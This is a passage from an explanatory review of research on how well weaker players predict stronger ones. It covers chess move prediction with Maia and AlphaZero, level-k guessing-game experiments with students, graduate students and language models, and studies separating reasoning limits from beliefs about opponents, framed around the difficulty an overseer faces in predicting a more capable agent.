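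| Weaker version of Leela | Agreement with the strongest Leela (3200) | Weaker version of Stockfish | Agreement with Stockfish at depth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 28% | depth 1 | 45% |
| 1600 | 36% | depth 5 | 47% |
| 2200 | 48% | depth 9 | 63% |
| 2700 | 62% | depth 11 | 69% |

(Leela's ratings are on its own scale and aren't comparable with human ones.)

Here agreement falls as the gap widens, much more steeply than in the Maia data. But each weaker program only chose its own move and did not try to predict the stronger program's, so the figures show how well a predictor would do by assuming the stronger agent would make the same move she would. That method is crude, and a weaker agent that had studied the stronger one's games could presumably do better.

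Even in chess, how often two players agree depends on more than their strength. The Maia network trained on 1100-rated humans agreed with the strongest Leela on 57 percent of moves, more often than the 2200 version of Leela did. The strongest Leela agreed with Stockfish at depth 15 on only 47 percent. A low rate of agreement can mean that one player is much weaker, that two strong players have different styles, or that the position has several good moves.

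A stronger agent doesn't necessarily predict a weaker one well either. Stockfish at depth 15 predicted at most 41 percent of human moves, well below every Maia network. Its accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for players rated 1900 than for players rated 1100, probably because stronger players more often choose the same good moves as Stockfish.

### What newer models add

Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is currently the most accurate model for predicting human chess moves. It predicts 57.1 percent of moves on a standard set of about 884,000 positions, compared with 55.9 percent for the previous best model and 52 percent for Maia-2. Progress has been modest in the six years since the first Maia.

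Monroe and colleagues explain this by separating two sources of error. Weak players are inconsistent, so even an ideal predictor would often be wrong about them, and accuracy seems to level off at around 50 percent. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves takes a more capable model. Making the network larger improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Maia-3's biggest gains over earlier models without search, up to 5 percentage points, were on very strong players.

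This is the best support in the chess data for a modest version of Vinge's principle. A predictor's own limits reduce its accuracy more when the agent is strong. But the errors from those limits shrink as the predictor improves, whereas no improvement can remove the noise in a beginner's play. It is unclear how far up the rating scale this pattern holds. Maia-3's accuracy drops for players rated above 2600, and Monroe and colleagues don't know whether such players are harder to predict or the model isn't good enough yet.

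A player's earlier moves in the game also help predict the next one. Giving a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions raised its accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 percent. Most of the gain was in predicting weaker players, perhaps because their earlier moves show what kind of mistakes they make.

It is easier to predict whether a player's next move will be a serious mistake than to predict the move itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to do this, defining a serious mistake as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network was right 71.7 percent of the time on a test set where half of the moves were mistakes. Accuracy rose to 76.9 percent when the task was to predict whether more than a tenth of all players who faced a common position had made such a mistake there. They suggest that grouping players averages out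 some of the noise. An overseer who only needs to know when something is likely to go wrong may therefore have an easier job than one who needs to predict the exact action.

### Can people learn to find a stronger agent's moves?

The predictors in the Maia studies were neural networks, but *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) studied people. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal representations for patterns that appear in its games but not in human games, and tested whether top players could learn them from examples.

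They looked for difficult material, starting with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, only 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then tried teaching the candidate patterns to an earlier version of AlphaZero and dropped 97.6 percent of them.

In one of the resulting puzzles, the grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen three moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

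Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
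| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but its own counts give 9.)

Together, the world champions improved from 13 of 52 puzzles correct (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). The researchers had selected these puzzles to be unlike human play, so the low starting score doesn't show how well the champions can predict AlphaZero's moves in general.

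Four players is a very small sample. If studying the solutions had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in 16. The results by pattern are somewhat stronger evidence. The players improved on 8 of the 13 patterns, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, and Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant.

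It is also hard to say what caused the gain. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped settle this. The researchers ran that comparison with their AI student, which learned much less from random positions, but they didn't run it with the grandmasters. They call the human results a proof of concept, which seems right. The study is some evidence that experts can learn to find moves they would otherwise have missed, but it can't reliably estimate how much they improve or show whether weaker players would improve at all.

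The result is compatible with Vinge's principle. The grandmasters matched more of AlphaZero's moves because they had become slightly better at finding good moves in that kind of position, not because they had learned to predict moves they couldn't find themselves. They were among the best players in the world and had just studied AlphaZero's solutions, but they still missed 27 of the 51 new puzzles.

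## Do people guess correctly when told that their opponent is more sophisticated?

The level-k model has no rule for a player who knows that her opponent reasons more deeply than she does, but an experimenter can put a real person in that position by telling her so. Agranov, Potamites, Schotter and Tergiman did this with undergraduates in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*. The undergraduates chose lower numbers when told that they were playing against economics graduate students. That makes sense if they expected deeper reasoning, but it is much less clear that they chose the right numbers.

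### Undergraduates against graduate students

The 329 participants were students at New York University and the University of British Columbia. They played the guessing game with p = 2/3 in their classrooms, in groups of eight, and the winner got $10.

In the control version, 91 students played one another. In the graduate version, 99 students each faced seven economics graduate students, whom the instructions described as having "training in these types of games". The graduates had played among themselves a few days earlier, and each undergraduate replaced one of them in that game, so the undergraduates did not compete with one another. In the computer version, 85 students each faced seven computers that picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random, each number being equally likely, and the instructions explained this.

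| Opponents | Mean | Median | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 | Below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 35.1 | 33 | 25% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Graduate students | 28.6 | 27 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Random computers | 34.3 | 33 | 49% | – | – | – |

(The levels are the bands that Nagel drew around each predicted number.)

The mean was 6.5 points lower against graduates than against other undergraduates. About half of that drop came from the 10 percent of students who picked a number below 1. Without them, the mean would have been about 32.

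The statistical evidence for the drop is modest. When Agranov and colleagues compared all the choices in the two versions, the difference was not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.078). It was significant when they compared only the players at level 1 or above (p = 0.032).

In the computer version, students had a complete description of how their opponents would play. The best choice was 31.8, or 33.3 for a student who forgot that her own number counts towards the average. Only 49 percent of students chose a number from 30 to 37, so about half chose badly even though they didn't have to predict anything. This makes the graduate version harder to interpret, because a student who chose badly there might have mispredicted her opponents, or predicted them correctly and failed to work out the best reply.

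### The same people against changing opponents

Another 54 students each chose eight numbers at once, one for each possible mix of seven opponents, from all computers to all graduates. The experimenters then drew one mix at random and paid the students according to their choice for it. The average choice fell from 38.6 against seven computers to 30.8 against seven graduates, or about 1.1 points for each graduate who replaced a computer.

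Few students followed that average. As graduates replaced computers, 23 students (42.6 percent) lowered their number at least once and never raised it. Another 24 (44.4 percent) went up and down with no pattern. Five gave the same number every time, and two moved steadily upwards.

| Graduates among the seven opponents | Mean choice, steadily falling group | Mean choice, group with no pattern |
|---|---|---|
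| 0 | 34.3 | 46.4 |
| 1 | 31.3 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 46.8 |
| 6 | 19.2 | 45.9 |
| 7 | 16.2 | 45.4 |

The first group's average had to fall, because the group consists of people whose numbers fell. But the group is far too large to be due to chance, since eight different numbers written in random order would be in descending order only about once in 40,000 times.

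A more serious worry is that the answer sheet listed the mixtures in order, which could have suggested to students that their answers should move steadily in one direction. Agranov and colleagues reply that nearly half of the answers did not move that way. So the sheet did not influence everyone, but it may still have influenced some of the 23.

Learning about their opponents' sophistication made no visible difference to the group with no pattern, which stayed near 45 against all opponents. These students also did badly against seven computers, so their problem was probably not that they failed to imagine what graduates would do.

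### What the steady group believed about the graduates

Nobody asked the students what they expected the graduates to choose, so we have to infer their expectations from their choices, assuming that each student chose the best response to her beliefs. We write g for the average choice a student expected from the graduates.

The simplest calculation uses the choice against seven graduates. If a student ignores her own effect on the average, her best response is two thirds of g. The group's mean choice was 16.2, so

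g = 16.2 × 3/2 = 24.3.

If she does count her own number x, the group's average is (7g + x)/8. Setting x equal to two thirds of that average gives x = 7g/11. Since x is 16.2, g = 16.2 × 11/7 = 25.5.

We can also estimate g from the rate at which the choices fell. They dropped by 18.1 points over seven replacements, or 2.59 per replacement. Replacing a computer, which averages 50, with a graduate who chooses g lowers the average of the seven opponents by (50 − g)/7, and the best response falls by two thirds of that. Solving 2.59 = (2/3) × (50 − g)/7 gives g = 22.9. If the average includes the student's own number, the equation is 2.59 = (50 − g)/11, and g = 21.6.

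| Method | Own number ignored | Own number counted |
|---|---|---|
| Choice against seven graduates | 24.3 | 25.5 |
| Fall per added graduate | 22.9 | 21.6 |

All four estimates are close to 22, the level-2 choice, so the steady group seems to have expected the graduates to reason roughly two steps deep.

Agranov and colleagues give two different figures for this belief in the same paragraph. They first infer from the fall of 2.6 points per graduate that the students expected an average of 14.8. A few lines later they refer to each added graduate as a guess of 24.3. Only the second figure fits their data. A student who expected 14.8 should have picked about 10 against seven graduates, not 16, and her choices should have fallen by more than 3 points per graduate. (14.8 happens to be the level-3 choice, which may be where it came from, but they don't show a derivation.)

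In a footnote, Agranov and colleagues call the students' beliefs about the graduates mistaken, but they don't report what the graduates chose or how many of the undergraduates won. We therefore don't know the size or direction of the students' error. The number they expected was almost 20 points too high if the graduates averaged 5, but too low if the graduates averaged 30 because they too doubted one another.

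The experiment shows that many people change their predictions when they hear that an opponent is more sophisticated, but it can't show whether the new predictions were accurate. Unfortunately, the one number that would show how well the undergraduates predicted more sophisticated players is missing.

### "They are one level above me"

Agranov and colleagues wanted a theoretical prediction to compare with their results, but the standard models don't give one. They therefore assumed that a level-k player who hears that her opponents are more sophisticated believes they are all exactly at level k+1 and best responds to that belief.

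A level-2 student picks 22 against her classmates. She expects graduates to pick 15, so against them she picks 10. A level-1 student picks 33 against her classmates, but she expects graduates to pick 22, so against them she picks 15. Each student ends up two levels above where she started. Agranov and colleagues think a student's usual level isn't the limit of her ability, because she can easily work out one more best response.

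The steady group gives the assumption some support. Its median choice against seven graduates was 15, which is what a level-1 student should pick. But a deeper student who thought the graduates were only level-2 would also pick 15. The choices against computers don't help distinguish these two kinds of student, because every student who reasons at all should pick about 32 there.

The graduate version fits much less well. If the assumption were right, level-1 students would have moved down to 15 against graduates and level-2 students to 10, so no student at level 1 or above would have chosen near 33 or 22. But 40 percent of the choices were near those two numbers. Only 5 percent were near 15, where a quarter should have been if the groups were alike. Many students apparently ignored the description of the graduates, or didn't believe that it put the graduates above them.

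Agranov and colleagues introduced the assumption to make the theory tractable, and their main prediction doesn't depend on it. That prediction requires only that people expect lower numbers from a more sophisticated group and best respond to what they expect.

The assumption is still worth taking seriously as a rule that an overseer might follow. Suppose that a level-1 predictor who would normally expect 50 hears that the other player is deeper, and so expects 22.2. The definitions then give these errors (a minus sign means that she expected too low a number):

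| True gap | Number picked | Error without the warning | Error with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | −11.1 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 27.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 35.2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Very large | close to 0 | 50 | 22.2 |

The warning removes more than half of the error even when the gap is very large. It also helps when it is false and the players are equals, because a level-k player is wrong about her equals too. But her guess is exactly right only when her opponent is one level above her. To do better, she would need to know how many levels above her the opponent is, and "more sophisticated than you" doesn't specify that.

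People may also adjust too little, or adjust for the wrong reasons. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* describes a study in which Bühren and Frank ran a guessing game with chess players and got much the same results as other researchers had with the general population. They then asked some of the players to guess the winning number among players of various ratings. The guesses were only slightly lower for higher-rated players. However, these players had already seen the overall winning number, so their guesses may not reflect what they would have expected beforehand.

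### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) replaced the graduate students with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In April 2024 the researchers recruited 72 students, mostly from quantitative subjects other than economics. Each student played a three-player game with p = 2/3 and a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The students got no feedback until the end.

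The mean choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). Half of the students chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average, but more than a third chose higher ones, by about 7 points. The number of students who picked zero rose from 3 against people to 11 against the models. Without the zeros, the means were closer, at 30.5 and 27.2.

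Part of the difference may come from practice rather than from the models. Every student played the human versions first, and people tend to choose lower numbers as they get used to the game, even without feedback. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against people was the first task. When Barak and Costa-Gomes dropped that session, the difference in means shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.153). In the remaining sessions, the share of zeros still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent of choices, which was closer to significance (p = 0.066).

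They also asked the students to explain their choices. Of the 11 who picked zero against the models, 6 said that the models could reason their way to zero or would already know the game. Another 4 expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose zero and share the prize. That is an odd expectation, because the prize is fixed and cooperation doesn't increase it. Some of the zeros therefore reflect a belief about the models' motives rather than about how deeply they reason.

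According to Barak and Costa-Gomes, students with high strategic ability accounted for much of the shift. They put 12 students in this category, based on tests such as finding the winning choice in a two-player game. In one passage, they report that 4 of the 11 students who picked zero were in this category, but their breakdown of the stated reasons gives 6. The claim needs to be tested in a larger experiment because these numbers are so small.

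The students who expected the models to choose zero were badly wrong. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the task to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, and both picked 50, which is what a level-0 player chooses on average. Claude described 50 as a compromise between guessing too high and too low. ChatGPT gave a similar reason but mistook the task for the "centipede game".

The mistake did not reduce the students' winnings. If one player picks 0 and the other two pick 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2. Zero wins because it misses the target by 22.2, while 50 misses it by 27.8. Any number below 50 beats two opponents who both pick 50. A student could therefore be wrong by 50 points about what the models would do, and wrong about why, and still collect the £3. Judging these students by their winnings would overstate how well they understood the models.

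We can roughly estimate what the average student expected with the same kind of calculation as for the graduates. With three players, choosing 23 against the models is the best response if they average about 35, or 40 if the student counts her own number. The models averaged 50. Choosing 29 against other students is the best response if they average between 44 and 51, but they averaged 29. By this estimate, the students overestimated the models' sophistication and underestimated each other's. This is only a rough guide, because in a separate two-player game only 17 of the 72 students made choices that were consistent with their own stated predictions.

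Later models pick 50 less readily. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game against opponents described in various ways. The models adjusted their choices to the descriptions and mostly picked lower numbers than people do. Their mistake was the reverse of the students'. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models overestimate how logically human opponents will play, whether those opponents are first-year undergraduates or experienced scientists, and often lose by playing "too smart".

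Both mistakes happen because a label like "language model" or "undergraduate" gives a player some idea of whether to raise or lower her guess, but not by how much. The right answer for a language model also changes from one generation of models to the next, so a person who learned in 2024 that chatbots pick 50 would soon have been wrong again.

### A game in which people hardly adjusted

In the guessing game, deeper reasoning means a lower number, so it is at least obvious which way to adjust a guess. Many other games have no such direction. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) studies one of them, a version of the Colonel Blotto game. Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. The best plan depends heavily on how the opponent divides her trips.

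In each of three tournaments in late 2025, every plan played every other plan. Only people entered the first. The second added a few language models, and the third had 207 plans from people and 207 from models. The people were volunteers, who could submit a different plan for each tournament. The main prizes were signed popular science books.

People's strategies changed surprisingly little across the three tournaments. The most popular one was to concentrate on five states and make fewer trips to the other four. About 55 percent of people did this in the first tournament, 50 percent in the second and 48 percent in the third. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people reasoned from the rules of the game and treated the models much like human opponents.

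Submitting the same plan three times may have been sensible, because plans with five strong states and a few trips everywhere else did well in all three tournaments. A player who had found such a plan had little reason to predict her opponents any better. She could have exploited one difference, since the models were far more likely than people to split their trips almost evenly (27 percent of the models' plans and 7 percent of people's in the third tournament). But the prizes were small, and reusing a plan saved effort.

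People took all of the top ten places in both tournaments with models, and Dagaev and colleagues report that humans outperformed the models. But their leaderboard shows that some models scored well above the human average. In the third tournament, plans from models averaged about 175 points and plans from people about 238, calculated from the total points available. The models ranged from the strongest of the time to some very small ones. Plans from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, and those from Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 also comfortably beat the human average. Volunteers who thought of "the models" as one kind of opponent were therefore grouping models that played worse than the typical person with models that played clearly better.

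### How deeply do language models play?

Early estimates suggest that a person who is told her opponent is a language model should expect it to reason no more deeply than people do in guessing games. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reports that its agents reasoned between zero and one step deep. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested six models and found that most fell short of typical human play. The exception was OpenAI's o1, a model trained to work through complex problems.

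In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, play a wider set of 15 two-player games against one another for 30 rounds each. They then estimated the average level that best explained each language model's choices. The estimates ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 under the level-k model and from 0.44 to 1.25 under the cognitive hierarchy model. When the language models could see the full history of earlier rounds, all the estimates rose, to between 1.03 and 1.54.

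Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates for people in two-player games were between 0.51 and 0.59, so most of these models already played at least as deeply as people do. The comparison is loose because the games were different. The method also did not allow for levels above 3, and these models are now old.

More importantly, the estimates describe the level that a model showed, which may be lower than the highest level it could reach. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, came closer to measuring that limit with four games in which each level up to at least 9 has its own action, so that an action reveals the player's level. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly 2 less than her opponent gets a bonus of 24. Level-0 players ask for 70, level-1 players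 for 68, level-2 players for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, and for deeper opponents they stated the level outright. In the other, the model had to work out the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random errors. The correct response was always to play one level above the opponent. The table gives the range across the four models:

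| Game | Opponent's level described: exactly right | Opponent's level described: within one level | Past moves only: exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 96–100% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 96–100% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining over a fixed total | 49–88% | 89–94% | 1–3% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 81–98% | 55–66% |

A level of 1, typical of the older models, would therefore be a very poor guide to how deeply a newer model can play. When the instructions specify the opponent's level, the newer models can follow the chain of reasoning for up to ten steps. They often reach the exact level and nearly always come within one of it. Sonnet had the lowest exact scores because it usually stopped one level short when the correct level was above 4, although its individual steps were correct.

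The undergraduates who faced graduate students knew that their opponents had training, but not how many steps the opponents would take. Knowing the size of the gap between them and their opponents was also what helped the models. When they had to infer it from past moves, their accuracy fell sharply in two of the four games.

Even a correct prediction didn't always lead to a correct choice. When the best response was at level 10, the models that saw past moves usually identified the opponent's level almost perfectly. In the first game they should then have asked for 50, the lowest amount allowed, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70, the choice of a player who doesn't reason about her opponent.

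## Are low levels a limit of ability or a belief about others?

Many of the undergraduates who faced graduate students still picked numbers near 33 or 22. Some may have thought the graduates would play like anybody else. Others may have known the graduates would go deeper but been unable to follow the reasoning that far. Both groups make the same choices, but the difference matters for oversight because telling an overseer how good the agent is can help her only if she has underestimated it, not if she can't follow its reasoning. Experiments that separate the two explanations find many players of each kind.

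### A model of when people stop thinking

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, propose a model in which a player takes another step of reasoning as long as it is worth the mental effort. If v(k) is the value of the kth step and c(k) is its cost, she stops at the first k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k+1) > v(k+1).

In Alaoui and Penta's model, a player keeps reasoning until the next step would take more effort than it is worth. The number of steps she has completed by then, k, is her reasoning limit in that game. A step's value depends on the payoffs, and the effort it takes depends on her ability. Alaoui and Penta don't think people consciously do this calculation, only that they behave as if they did.

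Her limit doesn't settle how deeply she plays. She plays one step deeper than she expects of her opponent, unless that would take her past her limit:

level played = the smaller of (her own limit) and (the level she expects of her opponent + 1).

Their main example is a version of the 11–20 game. Two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who chooses one less than her opponent gets a bonus, which is 20 tokens in the basic version. If both choose the same number, each gets an extra 10. Someone who ignores strategy chooses 20, so a level-1 player chooses 19, a level-2 player 18, and so on down to 11 for level 9 and above.

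Suppose that each further step of reasoning is worth 20 to Ann, and that the effort of her first four steps is equivalent to losing 5, 10, 18 and 30 (invented numbers). She stops after three steps because the fourth would take more effort than it is worth. Against a weaker opponent whom she expects to choose 19, she chooses 18 and gets 38 tokens if she is right. She could have gone one step further, to 17, but she would then have missed the bonus.

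Now Ann meets a stronger opponent, who takes four steps and chooses 16. The best reply is 15, but she can't follow the reasoning that far, so she plays at her limit and chooses 17. She gets 17 tokens, and her opponent gets 36.

Ann switches to 17 if she learns that the weaker opponent actually takes two steps, but learning that the stronger opponent takes four doesn't change her choice of 17. She would do better if she learned that the stronger opponent will choose 16, because players in this model can always work out the best reply to a given choice. They can't imagine an opponent who has reasoned further than they have. The model therefore implies that an overseer at her limit benefits from knowing what the agent will do, but not from knowing how clever it is.

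The model also includes a rule for how players act when they know they face a deeper reasoner, which level-k theory lacked. This rule is more pessimistic about players' ability than the assumption in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* that every student could reason two levels deeper than usual.

### Teaching people the whole chain of reasoning

To find out whether real players reason at the limit of their ability, Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, used what they call the tutorial method. Their first experiment had 120 undergraduates at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. They divided the students by degree (maths and sciences or humanities) in half of the sessions, and by score on a test of strategic reasoning in the other half. Each student knew which group she was in. Students in both groups chose lower numbers against maths and science students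 and high scorers (the higher-rated group) than against the rest (the lower-rated group), so they evidently considered the higher-rated group more sophisticated.

The method has three steps:

1. Students play the 11–20 game against someone from their own group and someone from the other group, without seeing the results.
2. Eighty of them take a tutorial that explains the chain of best responses all the way to 11. It contains no information about what people usually choose.
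3. They play again against the same kinds of opponents, who have not taken the tutorial.

If a student chose 17 because she expected her opponent to choose 18, the tutorial gives her no reason to change, but if she chose it because she could reason no further, she may now choose a lower number. Each step of reasoning lowers the choice by one, so the average change is easy to convert into levels.

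| Student's group | Opponent's group | Average change after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated | Lower-rated | −0.32 |
| Higher-rated | Higher-rated | −0.71 |
| Lower-rated | Lower-rated | −0.85 |
| Lower-rated | Higher-rated | −1.92 |

(The paper calls the first change insignificant in one place and significant in another. The other three are significant.)

The tutorial had by far the largest effect on students who, like the overseer of a stronger agent, faced opponents they considered better than themselves. After it, they reasoned almost two levels deeper, so many of them must have been at the limit of their ability before.

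In a second experiment, 60 students with middling test scores also took a tutorial, but knew nothing about their own rank or their opponents'. Their choices did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that the tutorial in the first experiment simply made low numbers seem like the right answer, or that students who had just learned the reasoning assumed everyone else knew it too. Either would lower numbers whether or not anyone had been at the limit of their ability. Alaoui and Penta conclude that the students in the second experiment had been responding to their beliefs about others all along, and that people with no information about an opponent tend to assume they are more sophisticated than the opponent.

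Not everyone who knew the full chain used it. When students in the first experiment played against others who had also taken the tutorial, only about half chose 11.

### Raising the stakes for one player

In the model, the limit depends on the stakes. If Ann's bonus rises from 20 tokens to 80, a step of reasoning is worth more to her, and she might take six steps instead of three. She can now see that her four-step opponent will choose 16, so she chooses 15. If the opponent's bonus also rises and he reasons at least as deeply as she does, her own limit constrains her again and she chooses 14.

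Testing this is harder than it sounds. If the experimenters raise only Ann's bonus and tell both players, she may choose a lower number because she expects her opponent to react to her higher bonus, not because she has thought any harder. Alaoui and Penta solve this with the replacement method. Ann plays for the high bonus against a number that Bob chose in a different game, in which he and his opponent both played for the low one. Bob never reacts to Ann, and she knows it. They then compare three situations:

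1. Both players have the low bonus.
2. Ann has the high bonus, and her opponent's number comes from a low-bonus game.
3. Both players have the high bonus.

A change from the first situation to the second must come from Ann's own thinking, while a change from the second to the third must come from her beliefs about an opponent who has more reason to think.

Among the 60 students without labels, choices fell at both stages. The first fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), while the second, of 0.55, was significant (p = 0.023). In the first experiment, only 40 students took part in this test. When higher-rated students played other higher-rated students, their choices fell by 0.74 as their own bonus rose, with no significant further change. The lower-rated students did not respond significantly at either stage. So higher stakes can raise some people's limits, but not reliably for those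 who find the reasoning hardest.

Alaoui and Penta also varied who the opponent was playing. Higher-rated students chose lower numbers against a lower-rated student who knew he was playing a higher-rated one than against a lower-rated student who was playing another lower-rated student. They expected lower-rated students to try harder against a strong opponent. Lower-rated students' choices did not differ in this way when they faced higher-rated opponents, as the model predicts for players already at their limit.

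### Sorting players one at a time

These results are averages, so we can't tell from them how many people are at their limit. In *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, Jin (2018) tried to sort individual players with ring games. In a three-player ring, Ann's payoff depends on her own action and Bob's, Bob's depends on his own and Charlie's, and Charlie has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. To find her best action, Ann has to work out Charlie's, then Bob's reply to it, then her own reply to Bob.

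A level-2 student chooses correctly in Charlie's place and in Bob's, but not in Ann's. She may be unable to follow the chain that far, or she may doubt that Bob will work out what Charlie will do. Jin removes the doubt by changing the order of play so that Bob sees Charlie's action before choosing his own, and Ann knows this. If the student still chooses wrongly in Ann's place, Jin classifies her as limited by ability. If she now chooses correctly, her earlier mistake came from her belief about Bob.

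The actual experiment used four-player rings, which also allowed the same test for level-3 students. It had 184 participants.

| Observed level | Students | Limited by ability | Held back by belief | Unclear or another level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 39 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

Jin reports that over half had reached their limit. That is true of the 77 students whom the test could place in one of the two groups (53 percent), but not of all 89 (46 percent), though both figures are close to half. The true number at their limit may be higher, because when Bob can see Charlie's action, Ann also doesn't have to imagine Bob thinking about Charlie. A student may manage this easier task but not the harder one.

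### Playing against perfectly rational robots

Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, took the most direct approach and told people that their opponents were fully rational. They analysed data from 293 students at National Taiwan University, who played four-player ring games and two-player guessing games against computers. They told the students that the computers try to earn as much as possible, believe that every participant does the same, and believe that every participant knows this about them. The instructions did not mention equilibrium or reveal what the computers would choose.

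Playing against computers fixes beliefs because every student has the same description of the opponent, and none has a reason to stop reasoning early in the hope of matching a careless opponent. Computers also don't benefit from money, so fairness and spite shouldn't affect anyone's choices. For comparison, the students played the same games against choices that other students had made when facing the computers.

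Chen and colleagues measured each player's order of rationality by counting how many rounds of eliminating dominated actions the player's choice survives, up to four. In the guessing game with p = 1/2, for example, a choice above 50 is order 0, 26 to 50 is order 1, 14 to 25 is order 2, 8 to 13 is order 3, and 7 or below is order 4. Unlike the usual way of measuring levels, this doesn't require assuming what level-0 players do.

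| Order of rationality | Ring games, against people | Ring games, against robots | Guessing games, against people | Guessing games, against robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 48% | 38% |
| 2 | 27% | 25% | 19% | 11% |
| 3 | 6% | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 15% | 25% | 16% | 30% |

The share of students at the highest order rose by 10 percentage points in the ring games and nearly doubled in the guessing games. The students who moved up to that order could follow the whole chain of reasoning but had used fewer steps against people. The average order rose by only about a third of a step in each type of game, because many students stayed at the same order.

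The students at order 1 are the most interesting group for the overseer's problem. In the ring games, 147 students were at order 1 against people. When they learned that they were playing fully rational robots, 65 (44 percent) moved up and 82 did not. In the guessing games, 40 out of 140 (29 percent) moved up, 82 stayed, and 18 dropped to order 0. Correct information about a stronger opponent therefore helped fewer than half of them in each game. Some of that movement must be noise, since about one student in six did worse against robots than against people.

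A student who knows she can't reason as far as a robot might not bother to reason as far as she can. Chen and colleagues reply that she still has a reason to. If she can follow three rounds of elimination, she knows that the robot's choice survives at least two, so her own best choice must survive three. But the test measures her limit only with three minutes per decision and modest pay. In Alaoui and Penta's model, a bigger prize could raise that limit.

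Students who did better on three questions with tempting wrong answers also reached higher orders. Against robots, each extra correct answer was associated with 0.57 more orders in the guessing games and 0.30 more in the ring games. The association was about a fifth weaker against people. Short-term memory made no detectable difference.

### Is depth a stable property of a person?

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found little evidence that depth of reasoning is a stable trait. A stable trait would let an institution test its overseers once and know roughly which agents they can handle. In the study, 116 students at Ohio State University played four undercutting games, in which a player usually wins $10 by choosing exactly one less than her opponent, and six two-player guessing games with various ranges and targets.

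A student had the same level in two undercutting games 58 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent expected by chance. For two guessing games, the rate was 35 percent, compared with 31 percent by chance. For one undercutting game and one guessing game, it was 27 percent, compared with 29 percent by chance, so a student's level in one type of game gave no useful information about her level in the other.

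Even if levels change, the ranking of people might not. To check this, one can take pairs of students and see whether the one with the higher level in one game also has the higher level in another. Chen and colleagues did the same with their own data:

| Comparison | Pairs that keep their order | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| Georganas: two undercutting games | 45% | 13% |
| Georganas: two guessing games | 22% | 20% |
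| Georganas: undercutting and guessing | 23% | 25% |
| Chen: ring and guessing, against people | 34% | 13% |
| Chen: ring and guessing, against robots | 41% | 12% |

(In the remaining pairs, the two students tied in at least one game.)

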